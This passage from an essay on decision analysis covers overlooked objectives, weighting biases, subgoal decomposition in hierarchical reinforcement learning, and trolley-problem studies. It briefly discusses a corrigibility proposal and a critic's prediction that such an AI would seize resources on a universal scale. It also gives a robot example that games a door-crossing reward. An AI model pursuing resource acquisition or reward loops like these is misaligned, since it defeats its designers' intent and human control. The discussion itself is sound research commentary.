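On average, students in every group missed slightly more than half of their objectives. Those in the third group were looking for an internship at the time. They had a week to think, with a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people, but they did no better than the others.

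Many of the missing objectives were important. Among the full-time students, 10% had failed to write down the objective they later ranked first, and 71% had missed at least one of their top five. The weekend students ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves, and their figures were higher, at 35% and 79%. The internship students rated importance from 1 to 9, giving an average of 7.4 to the objectives they had written and 6.8 to those they had missed.

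Recognising an objective on a list is easier than recalling it, and reading the list may also have created some of the objectives. Krantz and Kunreuther would point out that a student who had never thought about meeting senior managers might start to want this after seeing it suggested. Bond and colleagues included a made-up objective, mentoring other employees, in the internship ratings, and it scored only 2.9. The low score shows that students didn't rate everything highly, but it doesn't show that they already held the objectives they ticked.

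The counts also depend on how finely the master list divides goals. It listed improving one's résumé, becoming more attractive to employers and possibly getting a full-time offer from the same firm separately. Bond and colleagues deliberately did not separate means from ends, so a student who missed one of these may have missed only another route to a job she had already listed as a goal. But students matched their own entries to the list generously. One counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as a match for making good networking contacts. Bond and colleagues therefore think they overestimated how complete the students' lists were.

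They found a similar pattern in Keeney's work for Seagate Software. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with questions about customers, shareholders and other groups, and let them revise their lists. Together they produced 39 specific objectives, but each executive mentioned only 14 on average, or 36%. Only one executive mentioned contributing to society. The executives later agreed as a group that the combined list represented what the company wanted. This agreement is weaker evidence of forgetting than the students' ticks, because an executive may accept a colleague's objective for the company without having held it before.

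### Getting people to list more

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) looked for the cause of these omissions. They asked 94 students to list their objectives for buying a poster, showed them what they had missed and asked why. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, about 36% said they hadn't thought hard enough and 49% said they had thought too narrowly.

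Bond and colleagues also looked for narrow thinking in their earlier data by dividing each master list into four categories. In the first study, students had written an average of 2.60 objectives in their fullest category and 0.58 in their emptiest. Bond and colleagues calculated that these figures should have been 1.84 and 1.36 if categories made no difference. But they had ranked each student's categories by the number of objectives written, which guarantees a gap between the top and the bottom even if students think of objectives at random. If we divide 14 objectives as evenly as possible into four categories and draw six at random, the fullest category will contain about 2.5 of the six on average and the emptiest about 0.6. These figures are very close to the students' averages, so the reanalysis provides little evidence of narrow thinking.

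The experiments on possible remedies are more useful. In one, 158 MBA students listed their objectives for choosing a programme on a blank page, a page divided into categories such as "personal costs", or a page that began with four examples. The examples seem to have done harm, since students who saw them missed an average of 10.8 objectives, compared with 7.9 for those with a blank page. Students given categories listed more objectives than those with a blank page, 12.7 instead of 9.2, but still missed 7.9, apparently because they had described the same concerns in more detail.

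In the largest experiment, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship and then received one of six requests to add more. Five of the requests began with a warning that people usually miss more than half their significant objectives, that the missing ones are just as important, and that most people can find more if they try.

| Request | Objectives added on average | Students who added any |
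|---|---|---|
| Review your list, no warning | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any others | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any others, using four categories | 3.56 | 81% |

The warning made the largest difference, and higher targets led to more objectives. Students rated the objectives they added about as highly (7.23 out of 9) as their original ones (7.28). Bond and colleagues recommend that people try to double their first list. But the table counts lines written, and the experiment with categories showed that people can write more lines without covering more of what matters to them.

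Few people facing a decision have a master list to consult, but a generative AI system can now write one in seconds. According to In Business Phoenix's *Generative AI Can Guide Goals, but SMB Strategy Still Requires Human Judgement*, researchers who tested this found the individual objectives often reasonable but the lists incomplete and repetitive. The lists also included means objectives, which the researchers had asked the system to leave out. Keeney judged two of the lists better than most individuals could create but unsuitable for evaluating alternatives. The results improved significantly when the researchers asked the system to reason step by step and revise its list after an expert critique. An AI-written list could still anchor people as the four examples did, so it seems wise to write one's own list first.

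### From objectives to alternatives

People also overlook alternatives. Keeney (2021) describes an experiment in which more than 200 students at a German university listed ways to get more out of an upcoming internship. They listed an average of 6.66, then picked another 11.27 from a master list of 31. Only 44% had thought of the alternative they ranked first, and the average student had thought of 1.86 of their top five.

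Most of these "alternatives" can be combined. An intern can ask for a specific project, get to know her supervisors and attend a training course in the same summer. In Kowalski's terms, they are steps that could go into a plan, not complete options. The students also ranked the alternatives by how likely they were to use them, so the ranking doesn't show which ones would have made the internship better.

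In five studies of decisions that mattered to the participants, Siebert and Keeney (2015, *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*) found that people identified fewer than half of their alternatives unaided. Prompting them with objectives increased both the number and the quality of the alternatives they created. This is the best support for Keeney's advice. We would expect this result from goal reduction, since each objective gives people another starting point for working backwards.

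A later paper, *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?*, reports that prompting people with objectives can substitute for experience in some kinds of decision. The alternatives people created improved partly because they considered more objectives while creating them. An experienced person may therefore find good options partly because she already knows what to look for.

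Keeney also tried the method on experts. After the 2001 attacks on the World Trade Center, he ran a workshop on evacuating large buildings for more than thirty specialists, including firefighters and architects. They first suggested 221 alternatives, then listed their objectives, which Keeney and two colleagues combined into 19 major ones, such as saving lives and improving communication. Working from these objectives, the specialists produced another 179 alternatives. Small groups assessed 37 of the new ideas and found that some of the most useful, feasible and creative ones were new even to these specialists.

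The workshop had no comparison group, so a second day of thinking might have produced some of the 179 even without objectives. The specialists also didn't assess their original 221 suggestions in the same way, so it's unclear whether the later ideas were better on average. But even a few good new ideas could justify a day's work if they save lives.

### From longer lists to better choices

Bond and colleagues said in 2008 that they had no direct evidence that overlooking objectives leads to worse decisions, though they thought it likely. They cited Paul Nutt's 1998 finding that organisations made better strategic decisions when they considered more criteria. But organisations that consider more criteria may also be more careful in other ways, and it would be hard to assign criteria to them at random.

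Whether a missing objective matters depends on the options. The job applicant gave job X a total of 0.70 and job Y 0.66, based on pay and free time. Suppose she has forgotten that she also cares about her colleagues, and that this deserves a weight of 0.2. Scaling down the other weights to make room for it gives

$$V(X) = 0.56 + 0.2x, \qquad V(Y) = 0.528 + 0.2y,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the scores for colleagues. Job Y is now better only if $y$ exceeds $x$ by more than 0.16. If the colleagues are equally pleasant at both jobs, forgetting them costs her nothing, however much she values them. A student could therefore miss half of her objectives and still choose the right internship, especially if the best one on her short list is also good in other ways.

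A missing alternative can do more harm, as with the forgotten raincoat. But a new alternative helps only if it is better than the best one she already has, and finding and comparing alternatives takes time. To test Keeney's whole claim, researchers would need to randomly assign people facing a real decision to start from either their objectives or their alternatives, then follow up to see how things turned out. Bond and colleagues suggested a simpler experiment to test whether help with listing objectives makes people less likely to violate the rules of rational choice. The experiments on listing support a narrower claim, that most people have more to consider than first comes to mind and that a little prompting brings out some of it.

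### Changing the goal while the options stay the same

Other experiments change people's goal but keep the options the same. In *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates of value-based decision-making* (2019), Romy Frömer, Carolyn Dean Wolf and Amitai Shenhav asked people to choose either the best or the worst item from sets of products they had rated earlier. People chose the best item faster from sets of highly rated products, but chose the worst item faster from sets of poorly rated ones. Brain activity also tracked the items' fit with the goal more closely than their reward value.

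*Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* (Sepulveda et al., 2020) suggests that attention strengthens whatever evidence the current goal makes relevant. People tend to choose the snack they look at longer, and many researchers had concluded that looking at something makes it seem more valuable. But when Sepulveda and colleagues asked people which of two snacks they liked less, people looked longer at the one they were about to pick as the worse. Likewise, when people judged which of two circles contained more dots, or fewer, they looked longer at the circle they were about to pick.

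These results support Kowalski's view, because the same two snacks lead to different behaviour under different goals. They are weaker evidence that people's values are unstable. The experimenters could predict choices under both instructions from one set of ratings, which suggests that people still liked the same snacks and used that knowledge for a different task. A classical theorist would say that the instruction changed the outcomes, because pointing to a disliked snack now counts as a correct answer and therefore has higher utility.

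Krantz and Kunreuther's homeowners, who stop valuing peace of mind after a few dry years, would be a better example of changing values. If people do change their values in this way, a fixed utility function describes them badly, but it could still be a good standard for their decisions. Most people make mistakes in long division, but that doesn't make the rules of division wrong. We would need a separate argument to show that a homeowner is right to value the same protection less after a dry spell.

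### The cost of splitting an objective

Writing objectives down can also distort a decision. If an analyst splits the job applicant's free time into free evenings and free weekends, the weights of the two parts should add up to the weight she gave to the whole. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, tested whether people's weights add up in this way. Participants weighted three objectives, which the experimenters presented as three, four, five or six attributes. They gave an objective significantly more weight when it was set out in more detail. The effect was somewhat smaller when the experimenters inferred the weights from judgements of whole options instead of asking about each attribute.

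*Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reports an experiment in which splitting an objective sometimes raised its weight and sometimes lowered it, and offers one explanation. The weights people give may mainly reflect the order of their objectives, not how much more they care about one than another. Suppose the applicant only ranks her objectives, and the analyst gives one point to the last, two to the next and so on. If pay comes first and free time second, free time gets one point out of three. If free time is then split into evenings and weekends, which come second and third, it gets three points out of six, so its weight rises from a third to a half. Job X scored higher before the split, by 0.73 to 0.63, but job Y scores higher after it, by 0.70 to 0.65.

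The same arithmetic can also lower the weight of an objective that is split. If she ranks free time above pay but pay above evenings and weekends taken separately, splitting free time reduces its weight from two-thirds to a half. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers another explanation, that people start by giving every objective in a group the same weight and then adjust too little. Splitting free time gives it two of these equal shares instead of one.

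Many of these findings are averages over groups. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that such averages tend towards equal weights and don't describe individuals. If half of a group puts nearly all its weight on pay and the other half puts it on free time, the average will be close to equal although nobody weighted them equally. Still, the bias has been hard to remove. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tried instruction and training with local residents and students in a real case about regulating a lake and river system, but according to a review by Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, the bias appeared even among people who had been told to avoid it.

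Marttunen and colleagues then looked at 61 real environmental and energy decisions. In almost all the cases where they could identify the method, participants had first weighted the main objectives and then divided each weight among its parts. This can produce the opposite distortion. Suppose one main objective has two parts and another has five, and all seven parts are equally important. The second objective should get two and a half times the weight of the first, but people may not allow for this. In 71% of the 103 sets of weights that the researchers compared, the parts of the smallest main objective had a higher average weight than the parts of the largest. Some of those weights may have been right, since an analyst might divide an objective into many minor parts. The researchers accept that nobody can check weights against a person's true opinions.

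A related problem with long lists is that most of the objectives can get very little weight. In all ten cases with more than twenty lowest-level objectives, over two-thirds of the weights were 0.05 or less. In three cases with between 17 and 27 lowest-level objectives, the five to eight least important together weighed as much as the most important one. Someone who follows the advice to double her list should therefore probably shorten it again before she scores her options, by removing objectives that are only means to others and any that don't distinguish between the options.

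Keeney's own remedy for vague weights is to ask people for specific trade-offs, but their answers also depend on how the analyst asks. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, had 336 people consider a choice of apartment based on three attributes. In the tradeoff procedure, an analyst picks one attribute as a reference and asks how much of it would make up for a change in another. The weights differed significantly depending on whether the reference was the person's most or least important attribute. Using both as references reduced the problem. Sun and colleagues had no correct weights to compare with, so they tested for consistency. Classical decision theory justifies this test, because it requires the applicant to value free time the same whether she considers it whole or in parts. If she gives it a third of the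 weight one way and half the other, she has to change one of her answers, but the theory doesn't determine which.

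## Whether choosing subgoal by subgoal misses the best overall action

Splitting an objective into parts can distort the weight people give it. Splitting a task into subgoals carries another risk, because the best way to reach each subgoal may not be part of the best way to reach the goal. A florist who loads her van on a day without a driver has reached a subgoal that is useless without the next one. But an agent can also do badly even when she reaches every subgoal, in the right order, by the quickest means.

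### Two doors

Suppose someone in a large room wants to reach a lift elsewhere in the building in as few steps as possible. The room has two doors:

| Door | Steps to leave the room | Steps from the door to the lift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 9 |

Her goal reduces to two subgoals, leaving the room and then walking to the lift. If she treats the first as "leave the room quickly", she goes through door A and takes 12 steps in all, 3 to leave the room and 9 from door A to the lift. Each part takes as few steps as possible, but the whole route through door B takes only 9, because door B is 2 steps farther from where she starts and 5 steps closer to the lift.

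An agent can miss the best overall action if it decides how to achieve one subgoal before considering the next. Kowalski's train passenger can avoid this mistake by building whole plans and working out the consequences of each before choosing.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In Dietterich's method, MAXQ, a programmer divides the task into subtasks and the program learns to carry out each one. His example is a robot that loses a point for every move and must get from the left-hand room to a goal in the right-hand room. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower. A robot that has learned to leave the left-hand room by the shortest path will use the lower door whenever it is nearer,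 even from squares where the upper door would make the whole trip shorter.

Dietterich distinguishes two standards that a solution with subtasks can meet, and either can fall short of the best solution without them. To see all three together, suppose the room with two doors also has an open window 2 steps away, and the lift is 5 steps from the window:

| Standard | What it requires | Her route | Steps |
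|---|---|---|---|
| Recursively optimal | Each subtask has the best solution for that subtask alone, given the solutions to any smaller subtasks inside it | Door A | 12 |
| Hierarchically optimal | The whole solution is the best of those that fit the hierarchy | Door B | 9 |
| Optimal | The whole solution is the best of all, with or without the hierarchy | Window | 7 |

The hierarchy excludes the window because its first subtask is to leave by a door. She loses 3 steps by judging that subtask in isolation, and another 2 because the window is excluded. The second loss is like forgetting the raincoat, and she couldn't avoid it by comparing the doors more carefully.

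The first two standards coincide when each subtask can end in only one state. If the room had a single door and no window, the quickest way to that door would always be part of the quickest way to the lift. According to Dietterich, earlier researchers had not noticed the problem because each of their subtasks had only one end state. The standards also coincide when the nearest exit saves the agent more steps inside the room than it adds afterwards. If the lift were 5 steps from door A instead of 9, leaving quickly would also be the best way to reach it.

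However, a robot can reach the same door in different end states, for example with a flat battery or a fully charged one.

### Passing later costs back to the subgoal

An agent can avoid the first loss by including in the subtask what each exit will cost her later. Let $c(s,d)$ be the number of steps from her starting point $s$ to door $d$, and $r(d)$ the number from that door to the lift. She should choose the door with the lowest value of

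$$c(s,d) + r(d).$$

If leaving by door A adds a penalty of 9 and leaving by door B adds 4, the totals are 12 for door A and 9 for door B, so door B is the right choice for the subtask "leave the room at the lowest cost". Giving the doors values of −2 and −6 has the same effect in Dietterich's maze. With these values, the recursively optimal solution is also hierarchically optimal. It is also the best overall if the subtask allows every basic action, including climbing through the window in the room example.

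Her choice depends only on the difference between the steps she adds to each door's distance, but she has to get that difference right. Suppose she added 3 more steps to door A's distance than to door B's, instead of 5 more. From her present position she would still choose door B. But if she started one step nearer to door A, 2 steps from A and 6 from B, she would choose A and take 11 steps instead of 10.

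To know the right charges, she has to work out the rest of the task first. Dietterich describes a method, proposed by Dean and Lin in 1995, that starts by guessing the value of each exit, solves every subtask, recalculates the values from the results, and repeats. If the woman began with no charge for either door, she would choose door A in the first round. She would then find that door A is 9 steps from the lift and door B is 4, and choose door B in the second round. Dean and Lin proved that their method eventually finds the best solution the hierarchy allows, but solving the problem repeatedly may take as long as solving it without a hierarchy.

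In his experiments, Dietterich gave every acceptable exit a value of 0 and every other exit a large penalty, such as −100. This worked very well on his test problems, but it would still send the woman through door A. He accepts such losses because a routine for leaving the room quickly works for any destination, while one designed around the lift may be wrong for someone going to the canteen.

*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out that a designer using MAXQ can also compromise by making the destination a parameter of selected subtasks, so that the best exit can depend on it. With 20 destinations, the program may have to learn 20 versions of each of these subtasks, so this is worth doing only where the choice of exit makes a real difference.

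The value of an exit is an estimate of what will follow, so it shouldn't also count as a reward in the final total. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example in which even slightly confusing means with ends makes a program perform badly by the true standard. As a separate illustration, suppose a robot loses 1 point for each move but earns 2 whenever it goes through a door, because its designer saw doors as progress. Each crossing gains it 1 point, so with enough time it can earn more by moving back and forth than by going to the lift. Dietterich warns of a similar loop that can occur without such a reward. If the subtask for the right-hand room treats leaving that room as a success, the robot may go back and forth between the rooms forever.

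### How much searching it saves

Agents put up with these risks because dividing a task can make it far easier to solve. Suppose a program can move in four directions and looks for a 12-step route by trying every sequence of moves. There are $4^{12}$ sequences, or almost 16.8 million. If the program knows that a good route passes through a certain doorway after 6 steps, it can search each half separately, trying only $2 \times 4^6 = 8{,}192$ sequences.

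The program can save most of this work and still avoid the two-door mistake. If there are two doors, each 6 steps from the start and 6 from the lift, it can search for a way to each door and a way from each door to the lift. That makes 16,384 sequences, about a thousandth of the original number. The number grows with each extra door, because the program has to search onward from every one.

A subgoal saves less work when the search method is better. On an open grid, a program that remembers which squares it has visited needs to check at most the 313 squares within 12 steps of the start. With a subgoal at the halfway point, two searches of 6 steps cover 170 squares, which saves a little under half the work.

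In Dietterich's experiments, a hierarchy of subtasks could speed up learning but led to slightly worse results. In a navigation task adapted from Leslie Kaelbling, MAXQ learned about three times as fast as a program without a hierarchy, but only when each subtask could ignore irrelevant information. Otherwise, it learned much more slowly. Letting MAXQ choose again after every action, instead of finishing each subtask first, saved about one action per trip on average. The program without a hierarchy eventually found routes about one action shorter still.

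In a larger maze designed by Ronald Parr, MAXQ learned about ten times as fast as a program without a hierarchy, but it had to store 52,043 values, while the other program needed fewer than 16,704. This comparison is less clear, because the two programs explored the maze in different ways and Dietterich chose MAXQ's initial values carefully. He also built much of what he knew about the maze into the subtasks.

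In theory, dividing up tasks doesn't always make a plan easier to find. In hierarchical task network planning, a planner starts with a set of tasks and replaces each with a permitted set of smaller tasks until only actions remain. In the 1990s, Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Dana Nau proved that no algorithm can determine, for every such problem, whether a plan exists. By contrast, an algorithm can always determine this for a classical planning problem with finitely many states, although it may take an extremely long time.

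The difficulty arises because a task may reappear among its own subtasks, so the reductions can continue without limit, and because the planner may interleave steps from different tasks. An algorithm can always settle the question if no task can reappear in its own reduction, or if every reduction puts its subtasks in a fixed order. This result concerns the hardest possible problems, so a programmer who supplies a sensible hierarchy may still make a particular problem much easier, as Dietterich did.

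### Choosing between alternative reductions

When a goal has several reductions, an agent can choose between them by calculating the expected utility of each complete plan. Poole (1996), in *A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I*, describes a robot that wants to enter a laboratory. It can take a short route past some stairs, where it may fall, or a longer route that avoids them. The robot's utility is 1,000 for getting in or −1,000 for crashing, plus whatever remains of its initial 200 units of resources. The short route to the laboratory door uses 50 units and the long one uses 70.

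If the robot is sure to get in unless it falls, taking the short route saves 20 units but risks losing 2,000, so it should take that route only if the chance of falling is below 1%. If its subgoal were to reach the door using as few units as possible, it would always take the short route. Poole avoids this error by assigning utility to the robot's final state, so the robot has to evaluate the whole plan. His robot can also make later steps depend on what its sensors detect, for instance whether it is in the same place as the key.

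ACT-R, a computer model of human thought that John Anderson and his colleagues developed, uses a simpler rule. It represents skills as production rules, and when several apply, it selects the one with the highest utility. As Belavkin (2006) explains in *Towards a Theory of Decision–Making without Paradoxes*, the 1998 version of ACT-R calculates this utility as

$$U = PG - C,$$

where $P$ is the probability that the rule will succeed, $G$ is the value of the goal, and $C$ is the cost of using the rule, for example in time. ACT-R then adds some random noise, so it sometimes picks a rule with a lower calculated utility.

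Belavkin compares two rules for a goal worth 20. The first has a 0.5 chance of success and costs 5, so its utility is $10 - 5 = 5$. The second has a 0.9 chance and costs 10, so its utility is $18 - 10 = 8$, and ACT-R usually chooses it. If the goal were worth only 10, the utilities would be 0 and −1, and ACT-R would usually choose the first. The utilities are equal when the goal is worth 12.5. Changing a goal's value can therefore change how an agent pursues that goal.

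ACT-R's rule, $PG - C$, is an expected-utility calculation. Failure has a utility of $-C$ and success has a utility of $G - C$, so the expected utility is $P(G-C) + (1-P)(-C) = PG - C$. Belavkin objects that ACT-R therefore shares expected-utility theory's problems in describing how people choose. By this rule, a certain \$100 is worth the same as a one-in-three chance of \$300, but about 80% of people prefer the certain \$100.

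ACT-R's rule doesn't by itself solve the problem of the two doors. Suppose both doors are sure to lead to the lift. If $C$ includes only the steps needed to leave the room, door A has the higher utility, but if it includes all the steps to the lift, door B does. Whoever applies the rule has to decide how far ahead $C$ should extend.

### How people choose subgoals

Neither Poole's calculation nor the two-door example includes the effort of finding a plan. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022) propose in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* that people choose subgoals partly to reduce this effort. In their example, someone wants to go from work to the post office. She rarely makes that journey but knows the way to a café between the two, so she plans to go there first.

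In their model, heading for a subgoal has the value

$$-(\text{steps in the route}) - (\text{time spent planning the route}),$$

averaged over the routes and planning times that a search method might produce. The model adds the value of continuing from that subgoal to the final goal. It then judges a set of possible subgoals by averaging the results over all the journeys that someone might make in the same surroundings.

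This can make door A the right choice after all. Suppose the way through door A is so familiar that planning it takes only as much effort as 1 step, while planning the way through door B takes as much as 5. The total effort is then 13 steps for door A and 14 for door B. She should work out the route through door B only if the extra planning takes less effort than 3 steps. But she can't know exactly how much effort she would save without doing some of that planning, so in practice she needs an easier way to pick subgoals.

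The value of a subgoal also depends on how the person searches. In one simulation, a halfway point helped a program that examined every location in order of distance. It also helped one that used iterative deepening, which means trying short routes first and gradually allowing longer ones. But it hindered a program that wandered at random, because that program could easily have reached the goal without passing through the halfway point.

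To test the model, Correa and colleagues ran an experiment with 30 networks, chosen at random from the 11,117 possible connected networks of eight locations. Of the 952 people who completed the experiment, they kept the 806 who had learned to navigate reasonably well. Each person saw one network and made 30 journeys between locations that were not directly connected, and some shorter ones. The locations appeared in a circle in random order, so distance on the screen did not indicate the route. During a journey, people saw only the connections from their current location, but they could see the whole map between journeys.

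The researchers then gave participants ten journeys to plan. For each journey, they asked which location the participant would visit on the way and, in a separate question, which location they would set as a subgoal. This table compares several explanations of the answers. Each figure measures how much better an explanation predicted the answers than random choice did, with higher figures indicating a better fit:

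| Where people are supposed to put a subgoal | "Visit on the way" | "Set as a subgoal" |
|---|---|---|
| On the largest share of shortest routes | 4,666 | 5,598 |
| Where it saves most effort, with iterative deepening | 3,941 | 5,183 |
| Where it saves most effort, searching in order of distance | 3,403 | 4,413 |
| Where it allows the shortest description of the best routes | 3,073 | 3,930 |
| Between densely connected regions | 3,056 | 3,679 |
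| Where it saves most effort, wandering at random | 1,822 | 687 |

The best predictor was betweenness centrality, a simple measure of how often a location lies on the shortest routes between other locations. Its predictions were similar to those of the model with iterative deepening, so people may use something like it as a shortcut for finding subgoals that save effort. Choosing subgoals this way also makes the two-door mistake somewhat less likely, because going through a location that lies on many shortest routes often adds no steps.

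The link between the subgoals people named and the routes they took was weaker. When people had earlier made the same journey by one of several equally short routes, 75.3% of the routes they took were consistent with the subgoal they later named. Random choice among the shortest routes would have given 70.5%. People who more often said they would use no subgoal tended to take longer routes, but the correlation was only 0.29. Those who had learned the map well may simply have been better at both finding routes and naming subgoals.

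### Subgoals that leave room for other subgoals

A person who understands why she has a subgoal may protect the rest of her plan without calculating exit values. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine someone who cares only about baking a chocolate cake and has run out of cocoa powder. She wouldn't care if the oven melted or the leftover eggs broke after the cake was done, but breaking the eggs while rushing out to buy cocoa would make the cake harder to bake. They conclude that a subgoal carries implicit constraints against making other subgoals much harder.

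Their second example is a chef whose only goal is for a restaurant to succeed. When she bakes a cake for one customer, she doesn't know what the next will order, so she has reason to save ingredients and look after the equipment. She should also put the eggs where the other chefs will find them. Wentworth and Lorell say that this behavior requires no "special sauce" because it is a natural part of having a subgoal. Their claim is plausible for a chef who understands what the cake is for. But a robot with a separate routine for fetching cocoa would need a low value for finishing the errand with broken eggs, just as Dietterich's robot needs values for its doors.

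Wentworth and Lorell extend the idea to AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down, a property called corrigibility. Many different goals require some of the same resources, such as clean plates and counter space in the restaurant, so securing those resources is a widely useful subgoal. Wentworth and Lorell suggest building an AI with no final goal that would try not to interfere with such subgoals. Max Harms, who writes about corrigibility, replies that the chefs cooperate because they share a final goal. He sees no reason for an AI built this way to respect people with different final goals, and predicts that it would turn the universe into things like batteries, computers and robots.

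One reply in defence of the proposal is that the constraints would forbid this if it interfered with other subgoals for a wide range of final goals. Harms then finds the idea more promising but still doubts that fixed constraints would work. An agent that knows its final goal can check whether an action would harm that goal, but an agent without a final goal can't. Constraints also tend to be either easy to get around or so strict that the agent can do very little.

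Another reply to *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* extends the restaurant example to a head chef who may close the kitchen for renovation. This stops the other chefs from cooking or earning money there for a while but helps the restaurant in the long run. A strict rule against making other subgoals harder would forbid it. One commenter suggests using internal prices instead, so that an agent could use up a shared resource if the benefit exceeded its price. The proposal's defender accepts something close to this and says the talk of constraints was mainly meant to illustrate the idea.

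Giving each egg a value would work the same way as the charges on the two doors. If an egg is worth 2 to the rest of the chef's plans, she should risk a 10% chance of breaking it only when doing so saves her more than 0.2. She would then have a reason to be careful with the eggs, but she could still break some when the cake was worth it. But to set the value, she would need some idea of what she and the other chefs are likely to cook next.

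## Whether motives matter once consequences are counted

If a utility function includes a penalty for broken eggs, the penalty is the same whether the chef breaks them on purpose or by accident. Counting deaths likewise ignores whether they were intended. Suppose two passengers on two runaway trains each press a button that diverts the train from a track with five people on it to a track with one. The first wants to save the five. The second has recognised the man on the side track as an old enemy and wants him dead. In both cases five people live and one dies, but most of us would think very differently of the two passengers. It is less clear whether their motives affect what either of them should do.

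### The principle of double effect

The principle of double effect, which philosophers often trace to Thomas Aquinas, makes an action's permissibility depend partly on the agent's intentions. It permits an action with a bad effect if the agent is pursuing a good end, does not intend the bad effect as an end or as a means, and can expect the good to outweigh the bad. In Kowalski's example, the principle may permit bombing a military site in wartime even if some civilians nearby will die, but it forbids bombing civilians to terrorise the enemy. He also sees the principle in the law's distinction between murder and manslaughter. Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their consequences, see no moral difference between the two bombings if the results are the same.

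The principle covers two meanings of "motive". One is the agent's goal, which differs between the two passengers. The other is whether the agent's plan depends on causing harm. The two bombers may both want to end the war, but only one needs civilians to die for the plan to work. Kowalski's main examples, which are trolley problems, are of this second kind. In one, a passenger can press a button to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one. In the other, a bystander on a footbridge can stop the trolley only by throwing a large man in front of it. Both agents want to save the five, and both would cause one death.

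### The trolley experiments

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, put such cases to about 5,000 visitors to a website. They compared the answers of 2,646 people who had seen one of these two cases first. Of these, 89% thought that the passenger could permissibly turn the train, but only 11% thought that the bystander could push the man. (Kowalski gives the figures as 85% and 12%.)

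But the two cases differ in several ways. The bystander uses his hands, and he exposes the man to a new danger instead of redirecting an existing one. Hauser and colleagues therefore wrote a second pair of cases, in which a man called Ned or Oscar can throw a switch that sends the train briefly onto a side track. On Ned's side track, a heavy man's body will slow the train, giving the five time to escape. On Oscar's, a man is standing in front of a heavy object that will slow the train. Only Ned needs the train to hit the man. 56% of people said Ned's action was permissible, and 72% said Oscar's was.

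This 16-point gap is better evidence for double effect than the much larger gap between the first two cases, but the wording may explain it. Ned's story calls the man "the heavy object". *Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) compared similar cases without this wording and found no significant difference.

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020), a much larger study by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, compared the ordinary side track with a loop on which the victim's body is needed to stop the trolley. It reports the choices of 70,000 people. On average across countries, 81% chose to sacrifice one person in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. The order was the same in all 42 countries. The participants were volunteers, and about a third were young, college-educated men, so the percentages may not represent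 their countries. The consistent order is more informative, and Awad and colleagues think it probably reflects basic mental processes, though *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* points out that they offer no evidence for this explanation.

Most people cannot explain why they judge such cases differently. Hauser and colleagues analysed the explanations of 330 people who had approved of turning the train but not of pushing the man. Only 30% could name a factual difference between the cases as their reason, even though the researchers accepted almost any difference. Of the 23 people who judged Ned and Oscar differently and gave usable explanations, only 3 could do so. If people follow the principle of double effect, most of them seem to do so without knowing it.

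### Killing in the plan

Kowalski gives the passenger, Mary, and the bystander, Bob, the same maintenance goal: if a person is in danger of being killed by the train, respond to the danger. They can respond by ignoring it or by saving the person, and can save the person by stopping the train or diverting it. Mary reasons backwards from saving the five to diverting the train, and from there to pressing the button. The death of the man on the side track is not part of this plan. She discovers it only if she reasons forwards from pressing the button to its consequences, and in an emergency she may not have time to do that.

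Bob can't divert the train, so he reasons backwards to stopping it, then to placing a heavy object in its path, and finally to throwing John, the man next to him, in front of it. He also believes that anyone who throws a person in front of a train kills that person, so he reasons forwards and concludes that he will kill John. Kowalski describes this killing as a means to Bob's end.

Strictly speaking, even Bob's plan includes throwing John but not killing him. Bob needs John's weight, and the plan would work just as well if John survived the collision. Greene and colleagues notice the same difficulty. To condemn Bob, a defender of double effect has to say that throwing a man in front of a train is so close to killing him that Bob can't intend the first without intending the second. The defender then needs a way to decide how close is close enough.

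Kowalski's constraint against killing a person who threatens nobody avoids this problem. He counts an action as killing only if it initiates a death in a single step, because a definition that included anything that causes a death might stop Mary too. He argues that Bob's throw initiates a death in this way, while Mary's button only changes the train's direction. An agent can usually check for a direct effect with one inference, whereas tracing all the causes of a death could take any number of inferences.

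But this constraint separates Mary from Bob by how directly they kill, not by what they intend, so any agreement with double effect is partly a coincidence. Ned needs the man on his side track just as much as Bob needs John, but the constraint would let Ned go ahead because he only throws a switch.

Kowalski's practical defence of such constraints, that people often lack the time and knowledge to calculate well, also needs some numbers. If pushing John works, it saves five people and kills one, a net gain of four lives. If it fails, John dies as well as the five, a loss of one. With a probability $p$ of success, the expected gain is

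$$4p - (1-p) = 5p - 1,$$

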